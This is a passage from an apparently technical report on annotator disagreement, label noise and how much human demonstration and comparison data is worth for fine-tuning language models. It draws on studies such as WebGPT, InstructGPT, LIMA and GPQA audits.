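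Researchers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To be included, a question needed two experts who agreed with its author, or one who agreed and another who had clearly made a mistake. This filter worked well, but when a new group of experts reviewed the subset for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), they disagreed with the original answers to seven questions. For several of these, one of the original checkers had already had doubts.

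This checking is expensive. The creator estimates that each question took about two hours of paid time at nearly $100 an hour, of which writing took only 30 minutes. The whole project cost about $120,000.

Humanity's Last Exam is a larger set, with 2,500 expert-written questions, and its makers checked it less thoroughly. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. The research organisation FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on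 each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

A team at Alibaba later checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The team also looked for faults in the worked solutions and formatting, so the nearly three quarters of questions that they revised or left uncertain did not necessarily have wrong answers. But on questions with faulty wording or a faulty answer, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the corrections, which suggests that good answers had often been marked wrong under the original key. Models helped with the checking, so the new key may be biased towards the answers that models tend to give.

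Most of these faults are label noise, since a competent person with enough time can find and fix them. The 689 uncertain questions are harder to classify. Some depend on assumptions that experts don't all share, and others are in fields where the team couldn't reliably check the answers. Training data probably contains more faults of this kind than a well-known benchmark, because fewer people look at each item after release.

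### Differences between groups, and biases people share

If annotators disagree because of their values or tastes, the labels in a dataset depend on which annotators the developer hires. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 participants from 75 countries scored model answers from 1 to 100, and Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences vary with the person and the context. The DICES dataset contains safety ratings from a deliberately diverse group of annotators, and Jafari and colleagues report that demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement among them.

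Xu and Jurgens cite similar results from other research on socially sensitive tasks. Political and racial attitudes correlate with what people consider toxic, and community members label gang-related language differently from academics. But in one study, moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background did. For less sensitive tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits don't consistently explain who disagrees.

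Even a large difference between groups is a poor guide to an individual's views. In the Malaysian survey, 73% of young Malay respondents supported Bumiputera privileges, so anyone who assumed they all did would have been wrong about roughly a quarter of them. Hiring a more varied group of annotators makes it more likely that a dataset will contain different views, but developers still have to ask annotators what they think rather than infer it from their ethnicity.

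Other influences push most annotators in the same direction. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. If two annotators trust a confident answer that is wrong, and a third checks the facts and picks the other answer, a majority vote discards the only correct label.

### Why demonstrations hide disagreement

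All this evidence comes from judgements, because disagreement is easy to see when several people choose from the same options. Demonstrations usually have one author per prompt. If Aisha writes the answer to the question about Malaysia, the dataset contains 1957 and no sign that Daniel would have written 1963.

The disagreement still affects the model. Suppose 60% of a project's writers give short answers to everyday questions and 40% give long ones. Each prompt in the finished dataset will have only one answer, so the data won't show that other writers would have answered it differently. A model trained on this data may learn a mixture of the two styles, or it may associate length with some accidental feature of the prompts that each group happened to answer. The risk is greater when a few people write most of the data, as they did for WebGPT.

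Paying a second person to answer every prompt would help only partly. Two good answers nearly always differ in wording, so a developer can't calculate a kappa. Someone would have to compare the answers and decide whether the differences matter. Reviewers can also hide differences by editing every answer towards the same house style, which makes the data more consistent by imposing the reviewers' preferences.

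### Noise to remove or variation to keep?

Machine learning has traditionally treated each item as having one correct label and disagreement as error. Xu and Jurgens trace a large family of methods back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed estimating the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. An annotator who often differs from reliable colleagues then counts for less. This works well for a question such as when Malaya became independent.

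There is a good case for applying the same approach to preference data. Annotators are inconsistent, and many are paid by the task, which rewards speed. The audits of expert questions show that a confident expert can be wrong. Removing the worst disagreements also discards little data. In the experiment with 720 items, dropping the 10–12% that Dsouza and Kovatchev considered ambiguous raised the weighted kappa to about 0.7 in both formats, although removing the items with the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement. Perhaps most importantly, a careless label can look exactly like a sincere minority opinion, so a developer who keeps every dissenting label will also keep many careless ones.

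Xu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that developers should preserve human label variation for its own sake, not only when it improves a model, though they don't object to reducing label noise. They want developers to choose annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents, and to publish each annotator's labels instead of a single combined one.

Part of their argument holds whether or not one values diversity. Having more people label an item tends to cancel out random errors, but it doesn't remove differences in preference. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, asking 1,000 annotators instead of five will only measure the split more precisely, and a majority label would still record it as though everyone wanted a short answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on such labels can be just as confident when annotators are split as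 when they agree.

One argument for the single label is that a model has to choose one reply, and can't make it 60% short and 40% long. Xu and colleagues concede that one decision is sometimes unavoidable, and compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling but also records the dissenting opinions. For the question about Malaysia, a model could give both dates, ask what the user means, guess from the user's location or always say 1957. Whichever it does, some users will prefer another option. The choice also affects how a model scores. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade answers to underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

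This reply shows that keeping every label doesn't settle how a model should behave, and that a model trained on diverse opinions can still serve only some of its users. But the dissenting labels can still be useful. A developer who knows that annotators split over the date can have the model give both dates, while one who sees only "1957" has no reason to consider it. The psychiatrists' individual scores and interviews reveal a decision about disclaimers that their average rating hides, and someone at the company ought to make that decision openly.

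The two views also call for different spending. If disagreement is mostly noise, a developer can often fix it with better instructions and by removing unreliable annotators. Finding real variation takes several careful labels per item, and probably some explanation from the annotators, which leaves less money for new prompts.

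## What disagreement does to the value of a label

Whether a developer should buy several labels per item depends partly on how much one label is worth. If all disagreement were noise, the developer could decide by simple arithmetic, and the answer would usually be to label each item once.

### A model with one true label

Suppose every comparison has one truly better answer, and each annotator picks the wrong one with probability p, regardless of what the others do. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is:

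a = (1 − p)² + p²

Multiplying this out gives a = 1 − 2p + 2p², and rearranging gives:

(1 − 2p)² = 2a − 1

A developer can measure the agreement rate a but not the error rate p, because nobody has a list of the true labels. The formula gives p from a. At 73% agreement, close to the rate among InstructGPT's contractors, 2a − 1 is 0.46. Its square root, 1 − 2p, is 0.68, so p is 16%. Each annotator's error rate is lower than the 27% disagreement rate because an error by either annotator can cause a disagreement.

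The quantity (1 − 2p)² is also roughly the value of a noisy label relative to a clean one. Out of 100 labels, about 16 are wrong and cancel 16 correct ones, leaving a net 68 correct. Any pattern in the labels shrinks to about 68% of its true size. If polite emails truly beat blunt ones in 55% of pairs, a 10-point gap, the noisy labels show a gap of only 6.8 points. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a developer needs 1/0.68², or about 2.2, times as many labels to see the smaller gap just as clearly.

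At 63% agreement, towards the lower end of the usual range, a label is worth 0.26 of a clean one, so the developer needs about 3.8 times as many. If both options win equally often, kappa is also 2a − 1, so in this model a label's value equals kappa.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same shrinkage for test sets. If one classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) is more accurate than another, the margin measured with noisy test labels is on average only 1 − 2p times the true margin. The squared rule is an approximation that works best for faint patterns. It assumes that training averages over many labels instead of memorising individual mistakes.

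### One label or three

Suppose three people label the same item and the majority decides. At 72% agreement, each annotator is wrong 17% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 7.5% of the time, because at least two people have to make the same mistake. A single label is worth 0.44 and the majority label 0.72, but three single labels on different items are worth 1.32 in total.

In general, a majority of three is worth (2 − a)² times as much as a single label. Even when annotators are close to guessing, so that a is near 50%, the majority is worth at most 2.25 times as much and takes three times as many labels. In this model, single labels are therefore always the better choice when new items are free.

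Majority voting also discards the margin of the vote. At 72% agreement, a 3–0 vote is right 99% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is right only 83%, the same as a single label, because two opposing votes cancel out. Training on the vote counts instead of the winner would raise the value of three labels from 0.72 to about 0.75.

New items often do cost something, since someone has to find or write a prompt and produce the answers. Suppose preparing an item costs c times as much as labelling it once. Single labelling is better value as long as:

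0.44 / (c + 1) > 0.72 / (c + 3)

This holds until c reaches about 2.1. The break-even point rises with agreement, because reliable annotators gain less from a vote.

| Agreement | Chance that an annotator is wrong | Value of one label | Value of a majority of three | Item cost above which three labels win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 25% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 1.3 labels |
| 72% | 17% | 0.44 | 0.72 | 2.1 labels |
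| 80% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 3.5 labels |
| 90% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 8.5 labels |

WebGPT's comparisons took ten minutes each, so three labels per item would be better value only if preparing the item took more than about 21 minutes of work at the same wage. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers supplied four fifths of the prompts and models wrote the answers that contractors ranked, so new items were cheap. In GDPval, an expert needs about seven hours to do a task, and another expert needs just over an hour to compare the results. It makes sense to buy several judgements of each item when items are that expensive.

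A developer can also ask two people first and pay a third only if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but at 72% agreement it takes an average of 2.28 labels per item. The break-even cost of an item then falls to about the cost of one label. Dorner and Hardt mention that this strategy could make repeated labelling more competitive, but they don't analyse it.

### Why earlier studies give different advice

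In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) argued for repeated labelling at a time when online crowdwork was new and labels had become so cheap that preparing an item could cost considerably more than labelling it. They took 12 datasets, flipped some labels at random and trained decision trees, which classify an item by applying a series of simple tests. When items cost money, labelling every item several times could help a great deal. With very noisy labels, it sometimes helped even when items were free. Choosing which items to relabel generally worked better than relabelling them all.

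A majority vote isn't always more accurate than the best voter, and even when it is, the gain can be small. If three annotators are independently right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time. A buyer who knew which annotator was best could get almost the same accuracy for a third of the price.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reach the opposite conclusion in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* for cases where items to label are free. Their method trains a model on single labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often that worker matches the model's predictions, and trains again with more weight on reliable workers. They calculate that one label per item is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Annotators who agree 72% of the time are just above this threshold, since they are right about 83% of the time in the simple model.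 The threshold comes from an upper limit on the error, and in experiments single labelling did better even with much less accurate workers.

One of these experiments used small photographs in ten categories and simulated workers. About a fifth of the workers were always right, and the rest guessed. For a fixed number of labels, the method of Khetan and colleagues gave the lowest error with one label per image, but an older method of weighting workers gave better results as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The best number of labels per image therefore depends on the training method as well as the annotators. The method of Khetan and colleagues also needs each worker to label many items, and it would treat someone with a consistent minority preference as unreliable.

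Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting one label per test item is the best way to find the better of two classifiers if the budget is large enough. Calculations for more than four billion combinations of settings showed no exception at smaller budgets. The proof assumes that labelling mistakes don't favour the worse classifier, as they might if it had trained on part of the test set. The advice also changes if unlabelled items are expensive or if the designer needs to know a classifier's exact accuracy. They still recommend collecting several labels per item for a small initial sample, so that designers can find unclear instructions before labelling at scale.

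Their theorem doesn't cover training, where the evidence is mixed. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones. This contradicts the simple model, in which single labels are always best when items are free. A likely explanation is that real training methods partly memorise wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

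For language models, *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) recommends labelling most of the data once, training a model, and spending the rest of the budget double-checking the examples that the model gets wrong. This approach matched or beat the alternatives on tasks of varying difficulty. Dorner and Hardt cite the work as evidence that, with realistic noise, labelling more examples once is better for fine-tuning language models than labelling fewer examples many times.

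### Checking the model against real votes

The simple model makes a prediction that Stiennon and colleagues were able to test. Their annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that a single judge is right 83.2% of the time and a majority of three 92.5%. The majority and a further judge agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 ≈ 0.78

On comparisons with enough repeat labels, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, very close to the prediction. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, to label as many comparisons as possible.

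Differences in taste could produce the same match, so it doesn't show that the disagreement was noise. If 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary in every comparison and 17% preferred the other, annotators drawn at random would also agree with each other 72% of the time, even if nobody ever made a mistake. A majority of three would agree with a further judge 78% of the time. The formula depends only on how often labels match, so it works equally well for errors and minority tastes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same people again or find out why they chose as they did.

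The increase from 72% to 77% with a majority of three suggests that many disputed comparisons had a real majority on one side. If everyone had agreed on 44% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, two people would still have agreed 72% of the time, but a majority of three would have done no better than a single label, because earlier votes don't help predict the next person's choice on an evenly split comparison.

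Some comparisons are nevertheless much closer than others, and the model does not account for this. Agreement in the project ranged from about 65%, for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the strongest on the easiest. In the model, a label is worth 0.30 at 65% agreement and 0.70 at 85%. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an extreme example from the same dataset, in which two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States received 11 votes each. If every annotator had a 17% chance of error, 22 votes would split evenly only about once in 3,500 comparisons.

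There is also some evidence that ordinary mistakes cause some of the disagreement. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. One may often have noticed something the other had missed, although people also give way in discussions for other reasons.

Noisy labels can be worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels that annotators were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and that removing annotators with poor agreement didn't help. This is consistent with the simple model, in which a small batch of worse labels improves a dataset as long as its value of 1 − 2p is more than half that of the rest. If most annotators are wrong 15% of the time, a small batch of labels from someone who is wrong 30% of the time still improves the dataset.

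### When there is no single true label

When annotators want different things or understand the task differently, extra votes only make the label more stable. With a 60–40 split, a majority of three picks the more popular answer about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If the cause is an ambiguous question, as with the date of Malaysia's independence, rewriting the question would help more than collecting another hundred votes.

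Even measuring how annotators split takes many labels. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many are needed to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of people who prefer one answer to another. An even split needs 97 labels at 95% confidence, and a 70–30 split needs 28 at 75% confidence. At 97 rankings per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,207 ranked prompts would have needed 3.2 million rankings.

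To save money, OpenAI collected only one ranking for most of its comparisons of model outputs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that where contractors disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that particularly affects a minority group, for example, they suggest giving more weight to annotators from that group. To do this, a developer would have to hire such annotators and record who gave each label.

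An experiment with InstructGPT's reward models gives some idea of how much the choice of annotators matters. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the remaining group. The 95% margins of error are 0.4 and 0.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

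The gap of 2.8 points suggests that the reward models learned some tastes or habits specific to the contractors who labelled their training data. If contractors differed only through random mistakes, a model should predict new contractors about as well as the ones it was trained on, provided that both tests use comparisons it hasn't seen. The gap is small, but all the contractors worked for the same project under the same instructions, and people outside the project could differ from them by much more.

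The 72.4% is also close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. Whether this leaves room for improvement depends on the kind of disagreement. If every comparison has the same chance of error, a perfect reward model would match an individual contractor about 84% of the time. If contractors agree completely on some comparisons and split evenly on the others, no reward model could do better than 72.6%, and these models were already at the limit. The true ceiling is probably between the two, so more labels might have improved the reward models, but possibly by only a few points.

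### Should developers keep the disputed comparisons?

A developer who already has the labels can still choose which ones to train on. Two studies of this choice seem to give opposite advice.

Gooding and Mansoor took the summary comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' data that more than one person had labelled, and made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that matched the original data's mix of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

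The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The researchers suggest that comparisons with very high agreement often involve an obviously bad summary, so a model can learn to judge them from superficial features. On how well organised news summaries were, the scores of the model trained on a range of agreement levels matched expert ratings more closely (a correlation of 0.54, against 0.35 for the high-agreement model). On factual consistency, the high-agreement model did far better, with 0.75 against 0.35. The best choice of comparisons may therefore depend on which quality the developer cares about.

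The advantage of including a range of agreement levels is also less certain than it looks. The random set had nearly the same mix, so it should have produced similar results, but the model trained on it was less accurate. The test comparisons were also chosen at random, which favours training data with a similar mix.

Lin and colleagues recommend comparisons with a large and consistent difference between the answers. They used Anthropic's preference data, which has only one label per comparison, so they couldn't select comparisons by human agreement. They trained a reward model on all the data and kept the pairs whose answers it scored furthest apart. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a language model. GPT-4 judged how often the language model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset.

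| Language model | All the data | Best random subset | Best subset chosen by score gap | Share of data kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 69% | 75% | 50% |

The researchers tried several subset sizes and reported the best for each model, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. A random 60% of the data also beat the full dataset by more than 4 points for Mistral, so differences of that size may be chance. Still, selecting by score gap beat random selection at nearly every size.

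It is less clear that the reward models became better at predicting which answers people prefer. Their accuracy on human labels was about the same whichever pairs Lin and colleagues kept. Their "calibrated accuracy" improved, but this is calculated from the gaps between a model's own scores, so it rises when the model scores the preferred answer further above the other. The larger gaps may have made the scores more useful for training the language model, though the evidence for this comes from GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

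The two recommendations are closer than they first appear. Both studies found that the least decisive comparisons were poor training data, as the simple model predicts, since a label on an evenly split pair is almost no help in predicting the next person's choice. Both also found disadvantages in keeping only the clearest cases. Two of the three language models did best with 50% or 60% of the data, a subset that still includes many moderately difficult comparisons. Lin and colleagues suspect that stricter selection teaches the reward model an oversimplified preference.

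The studies also measure different things. A score gap shows how strongly a reward model favours one answer. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models trained on majority labels can produce a large gap even when people are divided. Selecting pairs by score gap could therefore keep those on which people hold strong and opposite views, while removing those whose two answers are very similar.

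## What training experiments show about adding more human data

The most direct way for a developer to decide whether to buy more examples is to train the same model on different amounts of data and measure the results, as OpenAI did for WebGPT in 2021.

### What each doubling bought for WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on different fractions of their demonstrations. They scored the resulting models with a separate reward model because human evaluations were noisy and expensive. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13 points. People would prefer an answer that scored 0.13 points higher only about 53% of the time.

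Each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. The final reward models trained on about 16,000 of the 21,548 comparisons, and the researchers kept the rest for evaluation. If the trend continued, the next three doublings would cost the following at ten minutes per comparison and $15 an hour:

| Comparisons used in training | Extra comparisons | Extra hours | Extra wages | Gain in accuracy |
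|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 16,000 | 2,700 | $40,000 | 1.8 points |
| 64,000 | 32,000 | 5,300 | $80,000 | 1.8 points |
| 128,000 | 64,000 | 10,700 | $160,000 | 1.8 points |

Eight times the labels would therefore add about 5.4 points for $280,000 in wages, which is about nine years of full-time work for one person. The third doubling would cost four times as much as the first and add the same amount if the trend held, but it might well add less, because nobody measured the trend beyond 16,000 comparisons. WebGPT's contractors also agreed with one another only 73% of the time (counting it as half an agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie), which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices.

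The comparisons were more useful for choosing among answers. When the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best, people preferred that answer to a single answer 68% of the time. Matching this lead of about 0.75 points would take nearly six doublings of the demonstrations.

### Thirteen thousand examples against a million

More examples help little if they are the wrong kind. InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations produced a better model than the far larger FLAN and T0 collections did. Ouyang and colleagues call the difference slight, but judges preferred answers from the model trained only on these demonstrations about 70% of the time against FLAN and 73% against T0.

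The researchers suggest that, besides having a different mix of tasks, public datasets contain too little variety in the kinds of requests real users make. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the tasks, the variety of prompts, the style of answers and the writers all changed at once.

The test also favoured the demonstrations. Its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did some of the training prompts, though the researchers made sure no customer appeared in both. Annotators wrote other training prompts based on uses people described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A developer who wanted a model to classify documents might have done better with FLAN. Ouyang and colleagues think the most broadly capable model would combine both kinds of data.

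### LIMA's thousand examples

A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an academic collection. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

For 300 prompts, crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models. They tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples, and to DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. In 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good.

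Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small fine-tuning dataset should be enough. In one of their tests, adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. A model could hardly learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples, so it must have learned most of what it needed earlier.

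The LIMA paper tested the variety, quality and quantity of training data separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points. Varied questions from Stack Exchange produced better results than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions. But increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the grades.

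The last result is narrow because all the extra examples came from one website and the grades measured only general helpfulness. The figure of 1,000 also understates the human work involved. Stack Exchange users had already voted on the answers, and Zhou and colleagues say the mental effort of constructing such examples is hard to scale up. With only 13 safety examples in training, LIMA responded unsafely to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

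### Style levels off before reasoning does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with measurable results, including maths, coding and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks. Accuracy, P, rose with the number of examples, D, roughly as a power law:

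P ∝ D^(1/b)

Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b). If b were 5, a doubling would raise accuracy from 40% to about 46%. The rule must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the researchers saw steady gains over the range they tested.

They then sorted the mistakes that Llama 3 models made on the maths and multi-step questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, much as Zhou and colleagues would expect, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

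The researchers also trained one Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it rated the LIMA-trained model's answers better in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model's in 0.24%. A judge that rewards a helpful style can therefore miss a large difference in correctness, which weakens the evidence that preference tests gave for the original hypothesis. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o usually rated the more accurate model higher.

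The maths-trained model had an advantage because its training and test problems came from the same dataset. Its score shows that 1,000 relevant examples can help far more than 1,000 general ones, but it doesn't show that the model got better at reasoning in general. All three researchers did the work at Scale AI, which profits when developers buy more data.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dispute persists because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. The paper measures the information a model needs for a task as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a chosen score. The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt.

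For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, so both sides are partly right. Program size is less useful for setting a data budget, because finding a good 151-kilobyte program may take a large dataset and a lot of human work.

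### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Developers also have to decide how to divide their money between demonstrations and comparisons. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this question with more than 1,000 training runs, each using 100 to 20,000 examples. They trained models separately for summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school maths. The models usually learned from demonstrations first and then from comparisons through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model.

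With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, it was better to use a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, a dataset of 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations worked about as well as one of 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. At WebGPT's 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison, the smaller dataset would take about 940 hours of work and the larger one about 4,600.

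Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially for maths. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, which made it hard for the model to learn to work step by step. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved maths results by 15–20%.

These budgets count examples, so they treat a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. The researchers also tried price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Comparisons were still the better purchase after some initial demonstrations, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper. The researchers estimate that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, based on published prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. Those prices give a ratio of about 0.75 to 1.5,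 which is still well within the range they tested.

The results show the general pattern more reliably than the exact split. GPT-4o produced the maths data and also judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers. For maths, the best mix was only modestly better than demonstrations alone. The researchers assumed that prompts were free, and they used only existing comparisons, whereas a developer could keep collecting new ones on the model's latest answers.

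### Scaling studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of demonstrations have mostly found the same shape of curve. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula of this kind:

L = C × N^(−β) + E

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the answers in new examples, and N is the effective number of training examples. E is the loss that would remain however much of this data the developer added. C sets the size of the loss above E, and β sets how quickly that part shrinks as N grows. If β were 0.25, halving it would take 16 times as many examples. The formula is consistent with both sides of the argument over LIMA, because the first examples bring most of the improvement but later ones still bring some.

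The gains from adding examples level off at different points for different tasks. In *SFT-TA* (2025), models trained to identify themes in text improved most between 100 and 300 examples, and increasing the number to 900 mainly made the results more consistent.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found gains with much larger datasets. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss by about 20% on one company's task and 8% on another's. These percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

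The experiments also compared new examples with repeated training on old ones. Training on 10,000 different examples instead of making more passes through 5,000 reduced the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The loss began to rise after about two passes through the same 5,000 examples. An automated judge's ratings of the answers on the task held steady or improved through eight passes, so a 20% lower loss doesn't necessarily mean noticeably better answers. The examples were unusually consistent, because a model had revised each answer until it passed an automated evaluation. Human-written answers that contradict one another might produce smaller gains.

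The returns on comparisons may shrink very quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the fact that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. At best, a model can use them to find the best of those answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected advantage of the best one over an average answer is at most:

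σ × √(2 ln(2M))

The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 16,000 comparisons to 128,000, as in the WebGPT calculation, raises it from about 4.6 standard deviations to 5.0. The actual gain can be much smaller, since it also depends on how far training lets the model move from its original behaviour.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and smaller reward models learned from them. The gain closely followed √(ln M), even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Growth proportional to ln M fitted some of the results equally well, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Because one model supplied every label, the experiment leaves out differences in taste between people.

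Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used far more human judgements, turning votes on Stack Exchange answers into about 15 million comparisons. Paying people $15 an hour to make that many comparisons at WebGPT's pace would have cost about $37.5 million. The models they trained had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and all became better at spotting deliberately flawed answers as the data grew. On questions with a correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did.

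More data did not clearly improve results on tests of subjective preference. The researchers suggest that the models became less sensitive to style as training continued, while some of these tests reward longer or more elaborate answers. Millions of votes from one community may therefore be of little use in predicting the tastes of another. Training on the votes first still helped when models were then trained on other preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons, and it helped most when those datasets were small.

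### Three reasons for a flat curve

When more data stops helping, the cause may be diminishing returns, too little variety in the prompts, or answers no better than the model's own. Performance can level off in the same way in all three cases, but they call for different decisions.

New examples improve the model less and less, even when they are as varied and well written as the old ones, because it has already learned the common patterns. The developer can only decide whether the next improvement is worth its price, as with WebGPT's third doubling.

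New prompts that were too similar to the old ones probably explain part of LIMA's plateau, since the additional examples all came from Stack Exchange. Better selection can't supply kinds of requests that the collection lacks. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that methods for selecting the best examples lose their advantage as the collection or the selected subset grows, and can end up worse than choosing at random. A developer whose prompts lack variety should pay for new kinds of prompts.

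The third problem arises when annotators write no better than the model. People preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to its demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues wouldn't expect imitation alone to take a model past 50%, although it might do so slightly by avoiding individual writers' lapses. Once a model writes as well as its annotators, more answers from the same people will teach it little, however varied the prompts are. Meta stopped commissioning demonstrations for Llama 2 partly for this reason. Better writers could still help, and so could comparisons between answers, because an annotator may recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.

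A developer can test for these causes fairly cheaply. If judges don't prefer the annotators' answers to the model's on new prompts, the answers are the problem. If judges do prefer them, the developer can compare two training runs, one with added familiar prompts and the other with the same number of unfamiliar ones. If only the unfamiliar prompts help, a lack of variety is the likely problem. If neither kind helps, diminishing returns are more likely.

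Few of the published experiments can separate the causes this cleanly:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the design can isolate | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | number of demonstrations or comparisons | quantity, for one kind of question | up to 175 billion |
| Ouyang and colleagues | the whole fine-tuning dataset | which dataset suits OpenAI's customers | 175 billion |
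| Zhou and colleagues | source, filtering or number of examples | variety, quality and quantity, roughly | 7 billion |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024 | number of examples for one task | quantity, for that task | 7 to 70 billion |
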